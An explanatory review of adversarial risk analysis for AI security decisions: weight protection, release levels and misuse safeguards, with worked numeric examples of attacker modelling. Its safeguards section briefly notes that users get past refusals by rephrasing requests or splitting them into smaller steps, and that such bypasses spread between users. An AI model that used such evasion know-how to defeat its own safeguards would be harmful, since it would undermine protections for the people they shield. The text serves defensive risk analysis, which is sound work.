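# Adversarial risk analysis for AI misuse and model security decisions

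## What decisions are at stake, and why does the model of the attacker matter?

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a method for choosing a defence against an opponent who also makes choices. The defender sets out what she believes about the opponent's aims, knowledge and means, forecasts what he would do under each available defence, and picks the defence with the best expected result. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) compares this to asking for a raise. The employee first works out what her boss values and how he will decide, and she has a reasonable chance of getting the raise only if she has judged him correctly.

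The attacker ("he", by the custom of this literature) is someone who wants to steal an AI model or use one to cause harm. The defender ("she") is the laboratory, company or government that wants to stop him.

### Weights, release and safeguards

A developer of advanced AI has to decide how heavily to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware and alter it. Weights are expensive to produce. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Weights are also files, and once someone has copied them, the developer cannot get the copy back. Protection can range from ordinary company security to measures meant to hold off a foreign intelligence service. Heavier protection costs more money and slows down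 the developer's own researchers, who need the weights too.

The developer also has to decide when to release a model, and to whom. Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale from closed to open. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people can use it through an app, or through a programming interface that lets them build it into their own software and sometimes train it further. At the open end, anyone can download the weights. Such an open-weight release lets researchers and small firms work with a model they could never have afforded to build, and lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines, but it is irreversible. Between the extremes, a developer can give different customers different levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Everyone can use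 Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

Safeguards are measures that make a deployed model harder to misuse, and the developer has to choose which of them to use. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, check customers' identities, and monitor for suspicious accounts and close them. None of these measures is reliable. Bengio and colleagues note that users sometimes get past them by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Safeguards can also make the model less useful to honest users. When Anthropic launched an earlier version of Fable in June 2026, queries on some topics went to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in under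 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledges that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The effect on honest users depends on how many of the triggers were false alarms, which that figure doesn't measure.

These decisions affect one another. A developer who publishes the weights has no further reason to guard them and gives up most of her control over safeguards, because users can remove them. Strict safeguards on a hosted model make a stolen copy more valuable to the people they shut out.

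### Choosing under uncertainty

In each case the defender must act without knowing what will happen. The standard account of how to do this rationally is expected utility theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces it with an umbrella. Someone is about to take a long walk and thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but having to carry the umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. These numbers are utilities, which measure how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. To find the expected utility of an act she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

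EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She should take it.

Now suppose she minds the rain less, so that the same outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8. Their order has not changed, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it. Similarly, a laboratory has to decide how much worse a theft of weights would be than slower research, not just agree that it would be worse.

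Decision theorists often read a probability such as the 0.6 for rain as subjective, a measure of how confident a particular person is, though the theory also works with objective chances. The subjective reading suits security problems, which seldom have a long record of similar cases from which to count frequencies. It also means that two careful people can assign different probabilities based on the same evidence. Often the difference doesn't change the decision. With the original utilities, taking the umbrella is better whenever the probability of rain exceeds one half, so a walker who puts it at 0.6 and a walker who puts it at 0.9 both take the umbrella.

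The umbrella problem is easy in one important respect, because whether she brings the umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains.

### Accidents and attacks

Hurricanes, power cuts and failing disks do not respond to the precautions people take against them. A backup generator can keep a data centre running through a storm, but it has no effect on the weather. A deliberate attacker, however, may learn about the defence and change his plans. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, treat this as the basic difference between protecting a target against people and protecting it against nature. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, make the same distinction between uncertain hazards and adversaries who can observe weaknesses and adapt.

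A defence against an attacker can therefore do its work in several places. It can change whether he tries at all, which attack he tries, and how likely that attack is to succeed. In symbols, if d is the defence and a the attack, and each successful attack does the same harm, then

P(harm | d) = Σ p(a | d) × P(success | a, d)

where the sum runs over the attacks he might choose, including none. The term p(a | d) is the attack forecast, the defender's probability for each of his possible actions given the defence she has put up. An analyst who gives each attack a fixed probability writes p(a) in its place, the same number for every defence, and is left with only the success term for a defence to act on.

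A stronger defence can also change how much effort an attacker puts in. In Zhuang and Bier's mathematical model, the attacker sometimes tries harder, to make up for his reduced chance of doing damage, and sometimes tries less hard, because attacking is less worthwhile.

When a defence makes one target, tool or method harder, the attacker may move to another. This is called substitution, and it is the best-known way attackers react. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) describes four others: the attacker may hide from the defence, find a way around it without changing his target, attack it directly, or put up with its effects. All of these have counterparts in AI misuse. A user whose account the company has closed can move to an open-weight model, come back under another name, disguise his requests, look for a prompt that defeats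 the filter, or accept that he will lose an account every week and budget for it.

### Three ways to represent an attacker

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for technical systems. It assigns probabilities to the events that lead to harm and combines them with the size of the harm. When PRA is applied to security in its simplest form, an attack is one of these events and has a fixed probability. In game theory, the analyst instead writes down what the attacker and defender each want and believe, usually as common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on), and works out what each would do if both respond as well as they can. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) also models an attacker who has aims and responds to the defender, but the defender is uncertain about those aims and assigns probabilities to the possibilities.

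An invented example shows how much a security decision can depend on the model of the attacker. A thief can steal from a laboratory by breaking in over the network or by bribing an employee. In a given year, the probability that someone tries the network is 0.2, and such an attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. The probability that someone tries bribery is 0.05, and such an attempt succeeds with probability 0.4. A theft causes a loss of 100 units. With no new defence, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 12 units per year.

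The laboratory can harden its network, which costs 3 and cuts the success rate of attacks there to 0.1, or buy a mixed package, which costs 4 and cuts the success rate on both routes to 0.2. Suppose also that hardening the network deters three quarters of the people who would have attacked it, while the mixed package deters nobody. The table gives the expected loss, including the price of the defence, under different assumptions about the thieves.

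| Defence | Thieves do not react | Those put off turn to bribery | Those put off give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Harden the network | 7 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Mixed package | 9 | 9 | 9 |

An analyst with fixed attack probabilities uses the first column of figures and hardens the network. If the thieves are determined people who will bribe someone instead, that money is nearly wasted, and the mixed package is the better buy. If they are opportunists, hardening the network is even better than the analyst calculated. A game theorist would assume particular aims for the thief and use only the column that follows from them. A defender using ARA would estimate how probable each type of thief is. If she thinks the two are equally likely, hardening the network has an expected loss of 8.5 and she chooses it. She switches to the mixed package once her probability for the determined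 type passes about 58%.

The pattern holds beyond these numbers. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved a general version of the problem, in which a defender divides a limited resource among several sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the resource on the sites where it has the most impact, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable site. Dividing resources in proportion, a common practice, matches neither policy.

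### How often do attackers switch?

The classic evidence for substitution is *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993), which analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. In the long run, fortifying embassies led to fewer hostage sieges but more assassinations.

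According to the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website, a later meta-analysis of five studies found that tighter airport security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more terrorist incidents of other kinds. The change in the total was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades as Enders and Sandler, so the meta-analysis provides less independent confirmation than it seems to. Few defenders would consider a hijacked airliner and a kidnapping equally serious, but these counts give them equal weight.

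For ordinary crime, by contrast, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, which checked 572 times whether crime had moved elsewhere or changed form. Such displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, while 27% found the opposite, a benefit that spread to places or offences the project had not targeted. When crime did move to other places, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction the project had achieved. After banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell and there was no sign of a shift to other robberies. The 26% figure may be too low, since offenders can move to places or crimes on which nobody collects data. It is also the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of offenders who switched.

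According to the Center, whether a blocked offender tries something else depends on how motivated he is, which alternatives he already knows, and how near they are. A casual shoplifter will not cross town because his local supermarket has put in cameras, but a career criminal may well learn a different kind of crime. AI developers face both kinds of offender. An intelligence service that wants a particular model's weights is about as motivated as an attacker can be, and has other methods available. Someone who idly asks a chatbot for something dangerous may give up at the first refusal. For misuse, the nearest alternative is often an open-weight model, and in early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best of these trailed the leading closed models by less than a year. Switching is therefore easy for anyone who can make do with a slightly weaker tool, but of little use to an attacker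 who needs the strongest one.

### A test for the method

None of this yet shows that a laboratory should use ARA. Modelling an attacker takes work, and that work is worthwhile only if it changes the chosen defence and there is reason to think the new choice is better.

A new ranking of risks meets the first condition only if the defender would spend her money differently because of it. In *risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Newswise's press summary of the bioterrorism work, Parnell argues that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can produce a different ranking of risks and may underestimate them. But in the invented laboratory, everyone who puts the probability of determined thieves below 58% hardens the network, as the analyst with fixed probabilities did. Switching from game theory to ARA may also leave the decision much the same. Zhuang and Bier point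 to earlier work in which the defender did not know how the attacker valued the targets. She hedged somewhat, but the solution did not change radically.

As for the second condition, a more elaborate model can also be wrong in more ways. Zhuang and Bier offer theirs for qualitative insight rather than as a basis for specific decisions, because the quantities it needs are often hard to estimate. For example, if the laboratory buys the mixed package because it wrongly expects thieves to switch when they would have given up, its expected loss is 9 instead of 5.5, and it would have done better with the fixed probabilities.

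## How does adversarial risk analysis work?

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) introduced the method, mainly for auctions. In security, the simplest problem it covers is the sequential defend-attack problem, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game. The defender chooses a defence, and the attacker sees it before deciding what to do. A company whose chatbot refuses certain requests is roughly in the defender's position, since anyone can test the refusals before deciding whether to continue.

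### Building the attack forecast

The defender starts with her own side of the problem. As before, d is the defence and a the attack, which may be none. Let s be an outcome, such as theft or no theft. She needs two things: u_D(d, a, s), her utility for each outcome with the price of the defence included, and p_D(s | d, a), her probability for each outcome once both sides have chosen. The expected utility of defence d against attack a is

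EU_D(d, a) = Σ p_D(s | d, a) × u_D(d, a, s)

where the sum runs over the outcomes. She does not know which attack will come, so she weights these values by the attack forecast p(a | d):

EU_D(d) = Σ p(a | d) × EU_D(d, a)

The sum runs over the attacks, and she picks the defence with the largest EU_D(d). The utilities are her own, and conventional risk analysis can supply the outcome probabilities. Banks and colleagues regard the forecast as the hardest of these inputs to obtain.

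To get the forecast she works through the attacker's decision as he would. If she knew his utilities and probabilities, she could calculate his best attack against each defence. She doesn't know them, so she gives him a random utility U_A(d, a, s) and random probabilities P_A(s | d, a). The capitals mark quantities for which she has a probability distribution instead of a number. "Random" describes her uncertainty, and the attacker himself may know exactly what he wants. His expected utility,

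EU_A(d, a) = Σ P_A(s | d, a) × U_A(d, a, s)

is then random too, and so is the attack that maximises it. The forecast is the probability that a particular attack comes out on top:

p(a | d) = Pr[EU_A(d, a) is the largest of all EU_A(d, x)]

where x stands for any attack open to him. Except in simple cases, the defender has to estimate this probability by simulation:

1. Draw one attacker, meaning one complete set of utilities and probabilities, from the distributions.
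2. For each defence, calculate the expected utility of each attack to him, and record the best one.
3. Repeat this for a large number of attackers, J.
4. For each defence, count how many attackers chose attack a and divide by J. The result estimates p(a | d).
5. Put the forecasts into the formula for EU_D(d) and choose the best defence.

If 230 of 1,000 simulated attackers turn to bribery once the network is hard to enter, the forecast probability of bribery under that defence is 0.23. Each attacker does what is best for him rather than choosing at random, so the probability reflects the defender's uncertainty about which attacker she faces.

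Before the defender can simulate an attacker, she has to describe his goals, what he knows about the system and which parts of it he can affect. The probability distributions she samples from are based on expert judgement, intelligence and records, each of which has its own problems.

### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, an attacker gains G from an undetected attack and loses 6 if the defender detects him. Not attacking is worth 0. The defender doesn't know G and considers every value from 0 to 10 equally likely. The attacker knows the probability of detection, q, and attacks when his expected gain, (1 − q)G, exceeds his expected loss, 6q, that is, when G is greater than 6q/(1 − q).

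| Probability of detection | Gain above which he attacks | Probability of an attack | Probability of an undetected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Raising detection from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the probability of an undetected attack from 0.68 to 0.04. An analyst who kept the attack probability fixed at 0.85 would have predicted 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34, because she would have ignored the attackers deterred by the higher chance of being caught.

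Suppose the defender loses 100 if an attack goes undetected and nothing if she catches the attacker, and the better detection system costs 50. The analyst with the fixed probability expects the system to save 34 and turns it down, while the defender using ARA expects it to save 64 and buys it.

Her decision depends on the penalty, though. If the attacker's penalty for being detected is only 2, perhaps because he lives where the police will not pursue him, the probability of an undetected attack falls from 0.76 to 0.28. The system then saves only 48, so she should not buy it. If she is unsure which penalty applies, she can include both in the simulation, and she should buy the system if she gives the higher penalty a probability above one eighth.

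The upper end of the distribution matters as well. No attacker in this example can gain more than 10, so with the original penalty all attacks stop once the chance of detection reaches 62.5%. An intelligence service that valued the weights at 100 would keep attacking until that chance passed 94%. If the defender leaves such an attacker out of her distribution, the simulation will never include him, no matter how many draws she takes.

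### Why not use a single best guess?

Replacing the attacker's unknown gain with its average, 5, would simplify the analysis but could lead the defender to underestimate the risk. She would predict that he attacks only when the detection probability is below about 0.45, so she might buy a system with a detection probability of 0.46 and expect no attacks. Under the full distribution, 49% of attackers would still attack, and the probability of an undetected attack would be 0.26.

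Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*, found the same weakness in a simplified cybersecurity problem. A company worth €7 million chooses a protection level from 0 to 9, and each level costs €50,000 more than the one below. A successful attack destroys all the company's value and earns the attacker about €2 million, while a failed one costs the attacker about €500,000. An attack's probability of success falls from 50% at level 0 to 5% at level 8 and 1% at level 9.

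The researchers first solved the problem as a game in which the company knows the attacker's beliefs and taste for risk. He attacks at every level up to 7 but not at level 8, so the company buys level 8. They then varied his beliefs and taste for risk 10,000 times. Level 8 was the best choice in only 25% of the runs and level 9 in 42%. In the worst case, staying with level 8 lost the company 42.5% of the best expected utility.

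With the same uncertainty, the ARA model recommended level 9. The coefficient for the attacker's fondness for risk is 1 in the game but can be anywhere from 0 to 2 in the ARA model. Based on the paper's figures, with success probabilities at their average values, an attacker whose coefficient is above about 1.15 would attack at level 8, but no attacker in the range would attack at level 9. Level 9 therefore gives the company a margin of safety in case it has misjudged the attacker.

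A manager might well have spent another €50,000 to protect €7 million without any model. In this sequential setting, a game theorist who allowed for several types of attacker, with the same probabilities, would reach the same answer as ARA, so the contrast is not with game theory as a whole.

### When neither side sees the other's choice

Sometimes the attacker has to commit himself before he can find out which defence he faces. His choice can then depend on the defence he expects but not on the actual one, and the forecast becomes a single p(a) for all defences. This looks like the fixed attack probability of a simple risk assessment. The difference is in how the defender arrives at it, because she now has to consider what he expects of her. If π_A(d) is his probability that she has chosen defence d, he picks the attack that maximises

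Σ π_A(d) × EU_A(d, a)

with the sum running over her defences. She doesn't know π_A either, so it becomes another random quantity in the simulation.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua, 2012) works through an example in which the US Department of Homeland Security is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and terrorists are deciding whether to try a hijacking. Marshals reduce the probability that an attempt succeeds from 0.8 to 0.1. If no hijacking succeeds, the outcome is worth 100 to the department without marshals and 80 with them. If one succeeds, the outcome is worth 10 without marshals and 0 with them.

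The department assigns probability 0.8 to facing an attacker who can analyse its decision, and 0.2 to facing one who expects marshals about three quarters of the time. For the analytical attacker, the simulation starts with the probability of attack he might think the department assigns to him, treating every value as equally likely. It works out what the department would do in each case, and the share of cases with marshals becomes the centre of the attacker's forecast of the department's choice. The simulation then draws the attacker's own utilities and probabilities to estimate how often he would attack.

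With 10,000 draws, the estimated probability of an attempt was 0.84 for the analytical class, 0.39 for the other class, and 0.75 overall. Expected utility was 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

However, the department did not need most of this analysis. On the same figures, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above the break-even probability of about 31%. The probability is higher than that for both classes, so the department should choose marshals whichever class it faces. A defender can save a lot of work by calculating the break-even probability first and modelling the attacker in detail only if her rough estimate is close to it.

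### How far does the reasoning go?

The defender is now thinking about what the attacker thinks about her, and she could add further layers of this reasoning. Level-k reasoning is a way to organise these layers. A level-0 player does not reason about the opponent and may act from habit or at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on.

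Suppose a laboratory can watch only one of its two doors, and out of habit it watches the front. A level-1 burglar goes to the back, so a level-2 defender watches the back. A level-3 burglar expects this and goes to the front, so a level-4 defender watches the front again. If the burglar is in fact level-1, the level-4 defender has reasoned too far ahead and does as badly as a defender who has not reasoned at all.

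Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. That is some reason to stop at a low level. But a professional intelligence service that plans an operation for months may not behave like the players in those experiments.

Each level also requires more judgements than the last. For a level-1 analysis of a simultaneous problem, the defender has to assess the attacker's utilities, his probabilities for the outcomes and his forecast of her choice. For level 2, she derives that forecast by also assessing the utilities and outcome probabilities he attributes to her, and what he thinks she expects him to do.

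Rios and Rios Insua stop adding levels when the defender has no information for the next one. At that point she assigns a probability distribution directly, using whatever she still knows, or a noninformative one if she knows nothing. A noninformative distribution is meant to favour no possibility over another, like the equal weighting in the air marshal example. She then varies the distribution she assigned to see whether the recommended defence changes. If it does, she needs more intelligence before she can rely on the recommendation.

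The check is necessary because a noninformative distribution can still have a large effect. If the burglar thinks the laboratory is equally likely to watch either door, a small advantage, such as a shorter walk to the car, determines which one he chooses. Everything the defender infers from his choice then depends on that advantage.

Another way to deal with the regress is the mirror equilibrium. The defender forecasts what the attacker will do and what he expects her to do, and looks for a pair of forecasts that each follow from the other. Both forecasts are her own beliefs, so the attacker doesn't have to share or even know them. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), which is about routing a convoy through a city during an insurgency, suggests this approach for opponents who don't fully know the payoffs and have to learn as they go.

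### Recovery after an attack

Defenders can often act again once an attack has happened. A laboratory that discovers a theft can alert the police and warn other companies, and a company that discovers misuse can close accounts. In a defend-attack-defend problem, the defender chooses a first defence d1, the attacker responds, both see the outcome s, and she chooses a recovery action d2. Rios and Rios Insua solve it backwards. For every combination of first defence and outcome, the defender finds her best recovery action, which can be written d2*(d1, s). The expected utility of the first defence against attack a is then

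EU_D(d1, a) = Σ p_D(s | d1, a) × u_D(d1, s, d2*(d1, s))

She then proceeds as before, weighting by p(a | d1) and picking the best d1. An expensive first defence can lose its appeal once she considers that she could repair most of the damage cheaply.

The attacker also considers recovery, because it affects how much he gets to keep. Suppose the defender in the detection example announces a plan that would halve the gain from an undetected attack. With a detection probability of 0.2, the attacker now needs a G above 3 instead of 1.5, and the probability that he attacks falls from 0.85 to 0.70. This works only if he believes that she will carry out the plan. She is uncertain about his forecast of her recovery action, so she has to draw it in the simulation along with the other uncertain quantities. A recovery plan is unlikely to deter the theft of model weights, because she can't get the copy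 back and so may do little to reduce the thief's gain.

### Defences the attacker cannot see

If the defender in the detection example secretly raises q from 0.2 to 0.6, the attacker still expects 0.2 and attacks with probability 0.85. The probability of an undetected attack is then 0.34, as predicted by the analyst who kept the attack probability fixed. Her model is correct only when the defence is hidden. The probability of catching an attacker is 0.51 if the system is secret and 0.06 if he knows about it. A defender who mainly wants to prevent losses should therefore let attackers know about the system, while one who wants to identify and remove them may prefer to keep it secret.

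Attackers can also learn from what they do see. Rios and Rios Insua describe a defender who has a fixed amount of protection divided equally between two sites. The attacker knows the total but not the division, and will attack one site. A site's probability of surviving an attack equals its share of the protection. The defender can move some protection from one site to the other, and the attacker will see how much she moves. If he knew the original division, her best policy would be to move nothing, which gives a survival probability of 0.5 whichever site he attacks.

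The defender believes, however, that the attacker overestimates the protection at Site 1. The simulation must model how he would revise that estimate after each possible move, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Her best move is to shift 15% of the total from Site 1 to Site 2, which leaves them with 35% and 65%. She then expects him to attack Site 2, the stronger one, with probability 0.94. The expected probability of survival rises to 0.35 × 0.06 + 0.65 × 0.94 = 0.63. If she moved much more, he would suspect that Site 1 was now the weak one.

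This improvement brings a new risk, because if he attacks Site 1 after all, it survives with probability only 0.35. The move is better than the equal division as long as the probability of an attack on Site 1 is below one half, so her forecast can be quite inaccurate and the move will still be the better choice. But an attacker with an informant inside the organisation would learn which site is weak and attack it.

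### Several attackers

With more than one attacker, the defender needs a probability for each combination of the attackers' actions. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), supporting one player in a simultaneous game with n players takes n − 1 probability distributions under ARA and n × (n − 1) in a Bayesian game, so three players require two distributions instead of six. ARA needs fewer because it supports only one player, but each one may still take a lot of work.

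The number of combinations grows quickly, so Banks and colleagues suggest reducing it by treating the opponents' actions as conditionally independent. This means that once the defender has accounted for the factors that affect all the attackers, knowing one attacker's choice doesn't help her predict another's.

Leaving out part of that common background can distort her estimate of the risk. Suppose that ten attackers, each like the one in the detection example, face a detection probability of 0.6. If their gains are independent, the probability that at least one attack goes undetected is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%. If they all hope to sell to the same buyer, G is the same for everyone, so there is a 10% chance that all ten attack and a 90% chance that nobody does. The probability of at least one undetected attack is then about 10%. The expected number of undetected attacks is 0.4 in both cases,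 but with a common buyer they come about four at a time. For a laboratory guarding one set of weights, the first theft causes most of the damage, so assuming independence would overstate the risk more than threefold. A company whose customers each suffer separately from fraud would expect the same total loss either way, though much of it might come at once.

Rios and Rios Insua left cooperation among attackers for later work. Such cooperation is relevant to AI misuse because one person can find a way past a safeguard and share it with thousands of others.

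### Attackers who do not maximise expected utility

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker calculates expected utilities correctly and chooses the best action. Rios and Rios Insua defend this assumption with research on terrorist behaviour, which they read as showing that terrorists tend to use limited resources where they can do significant damage with a high probability of success. That supports the claim that terrorists respond to incentives, but not the stronger claim that they always find the best attack.

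Rios and Rios Insua also discuss an earlier proposal by Paté-Cornell and Guikema, who made the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility for the attacker. If two attacks have expected utilities of 6 and 4, the attacker chooses the first with probability 0.6. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected utility would certainly choose the first. This is true, but real attackers make mistakes, and a defender who expects mistakes has reason to give the second attack some probability. The proportional rule is still a crude way to do this, because adding the same amount to both utilities changes the probabilities without changing the attacker's preferences.

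ARA does not depend on expected utility as a description of the attacker. In step 2 of the simulation, the defender can replace the search for his best action with any rule that turns aims and beliefs into a choice. Banks and colleagues mention prospect theory, a psychological account in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. For an attacker who does not reason strategically, the defender can work from his record. If x_i is the number of times he has taken action i, and α_i is a number expressing how likely she thought that action before she saw the record, then

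p(a_i) = (α_i + x_i) / Σ (α_j + x_j)

with the sum running over all his possible actions. Suppose he either attacks or does nothing in a given month, she starts with α = 1 for each, and he has attacked in three of the last eight months. Her forecast for the next month is (1 + 3)/(2 + 8) = 0.4. The record shows how he behaved under the old defence. It is a good guide to a new one only if he really does ignore what she does.

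### Three kinds of uncertainty

The defender thus has to allow for uncertainty about how the attacker decides, as well as about what he wants. Banks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty, using the example of a sealed-bid auction for a rare book. Aleatory uncertainty is about what happens once everyone has chosen. A bidder who was not allowed to inspect the book may win it and find it torn. Epistemic uncertainty is about her rival's aims, beliefs and resources, such as what the book is worth to him and how much money he has. Concept uncertainty is about how he decides. He may calculate a game-theoretic equilibrium or just bid some fraction of what he thinks the book is worth.

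In a security problem, p_D(s | d, a) expresses the aleatory uncertainty, and the distributions over U_A and P_A express the epistemic uncertainty. The defender handles concept uncertainty with a mixture of attacker models. She makes a separate forecast p_m(a | d) for each way of deciding m, gives each a weight w_m equal to her probability that it is the right one, and adds them up:

p(a | d) = Σ w_m × p_m(a | d)

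Banks and colleagues give the example of an opponent who is equally likely to be seeking an equilibrium, reasoning at level 1 or not reasoning strategically. In *Adversarial Graph Traversal*, the convoy's planner also starts with probabilities for different types of opponent.

A mixture of attacker types can change the value of a defence considerably. In the detection example, if 70% of attackers calculate as described and 30% ignore detection and attack with probability 0.85, then with detection at 0.6 the probability of an attack is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.325. The probability of an undetected attack is 0.13 instead of 0.04, and the new system saves 55 instead of 64. At a price of 50, it is still worth buying until the share of attackers who ignore detection passes about 47%.

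She can also update the weights with experience. If an attack comes after she has installed the system, the probability that the attacker is heedless is 0.255/0.325, or 78%, up from 30%. She would then have good reason to spend any further money on making attacks fail, since she can't deter most of the people still attacking.

The mixture covers only the models she has thought to include. If the model that describes how the attacker decides is not among them, it has zero weight, and no number of observed attacks will raise that weight.

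### Computing the answer

An ordinary computer can run the simulation quickly when there are only a few defences and a few kinds of attacker, and the detection example can be worked out by hand. The simulation becomes hard to run when both sides have many options, because the computer has to solve the attacker's whole problem again for every simulated attacker and every defence.

Ekin and colleagues give the number of random draws that the basic simulation needs as

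|D| × [J × (|A| × Q + 2) + 2P]

where |D| and |A| are the numbers of defences and attacks, J is the number of simulated attackers for each defence, Q is the number of outcomes drawn to evaluate each attack for each attacker, and P is the number drawn to evaluate each defence. With ten defences, ten attacks and 1,000 for each of J, Q and P, this comes to about 100 million draws. With a hundred defences and a hundred attacks it is about 10 billion.

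Plans that divide a budget among several targets require even more computation. In *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, El-Amine (2021) considered a defender and an attacker who each divide their forces among several battlefields in steps of 10%. Each side has 11 possible plans with two battlefields and 1,001 with five. He also simulated more attackers with each added battlefield, because there was more uncertainty about the attacker. The number of computations rose from over 1 million to 10 quadrillion.

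One remedy is to use fewer random draws on defences that are clearly bad. El-Amine's algorithm tries every defence a few times, then gives most of the remaining draws to those that look best or are hard to tell apart from the best. It uses the same procedure inside each simulated attacker's problem. With five battlefields, the algorithm took 44 hours, while an exact solution took 43 days even with formulas that replaced much of the numerical work. With three battlefields, the exact method was faster, taking 9 minutes while the algorithm took 24. The algorithm found the best defence in all 102 runs on one set of figures for four battlefields.

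He also tried the method that the book *Adversarial Risk Analysis* uses for a railway operator facing pickpockets and fare evaders. It starts from a random plan, changes one element at a time, keeps any improvement, and restarts from a different plan when no single change helps. With four battlefields, this method also found the best defence, but it took 56 hours, compared with about 5 for his own algorithm.

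Augmented probability simulation, which Ekin and colleagues adapted to ARA, avoids working through the defences one by one. The computer treats the defence itself as a random quantity and draws defences, attacks and outcomes together, from a distribution proportional to

u_D(d, s) × p_D(s | d, a) × p(a | d)

In this version, the defender's utility must be positive and depend only on her defence and the outcome. The computer draws defences from a distribution in which each appears in proportion to its expected utility, so the most frequent one is the best. To produce the draws, it moves from defence to defence. At each step it proposes a nearby defence and simulates an attack and an outcome. It always moves if the new utility is higher than the current one, and moves with probability one half if the new utility is half as high. It solves the attacker's problem in the same way.

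The formula for the number of draws in the augmented method does not include the number of options on either side, though harder problems may still need longer runs. In a simple test game, ordinary simulation was much faster at finding the answer to the nearest 0.1, taking 0.007 seconds against 0.24 for the augmented method, but slower to the nearest 0.01, taking 13.5 seconds against 2.5. In *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games*, Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2025) extended the approach to problems with several stages and continuous choices, such as how much money to spend, and applied it to a disinformation campaign. Even with the defender kept at level 2, they describe the computing requirements as "non-negligible".

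High precision is often unnecessary. The best defence is hard to compute mainly when several have almost the same expected utility, and then it matters little which one the defender picks. Errors in solving the attacker's side are more serious because they do not cancel out. If the computer stops before it has found his best attack, the simulated attacker is weaker than the real one would be. El-Amine warns that the defender will then overestimate how well her defences work, and may choose the wrong one. For cautious defenders, he suggests putting a margin of error around each forecast and choosing the defence that does best under the worst forecast within that margin, which sacrifices some expected utility.

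## How does probabilistic risk assessment treat attackers, and how well does that work?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) avoids most of the computation that ARA requires because the analyst does not solve the attacker's decision problem. She estimates the probability of each attack by asking experts or counting past attacks, then uses that estimate as an input, much as an engineer uses the failure rate of a pump.

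### Event trees

Probabilistic risk assessment comes from the nuclear industry. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree starts from the failure, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forwards wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail.

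Each path through an event tree is a scenario. The analyst calculates a scenario's probability by multiplying the probabilities along its path, each conditional on what has happened so far. In the invented laboratory described earlier, a thief tries the network with probability 0.2 in a given year and succeeds with probability 0.5. An event tree might split success into getting inside the network (0.8) and then copying the weights out before anyone notices (0.625).

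| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries | 0.80 |
| A thief tries but does not get in | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| He gets in, but staff stop him before he has copied the weights | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.06 |
| He copies the weights | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.10 |

A theft costs 100 units, so the expected loss is 10. Splitting the attack into steps makes it easier to see what a defence would do. An alarm that cuts the probability of copying from 0.625 to 0.25 would reduce the expected loss to 4. But this tree treats the thief's decision to try as a chance event, and the alarm doesn't change its probability.

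### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

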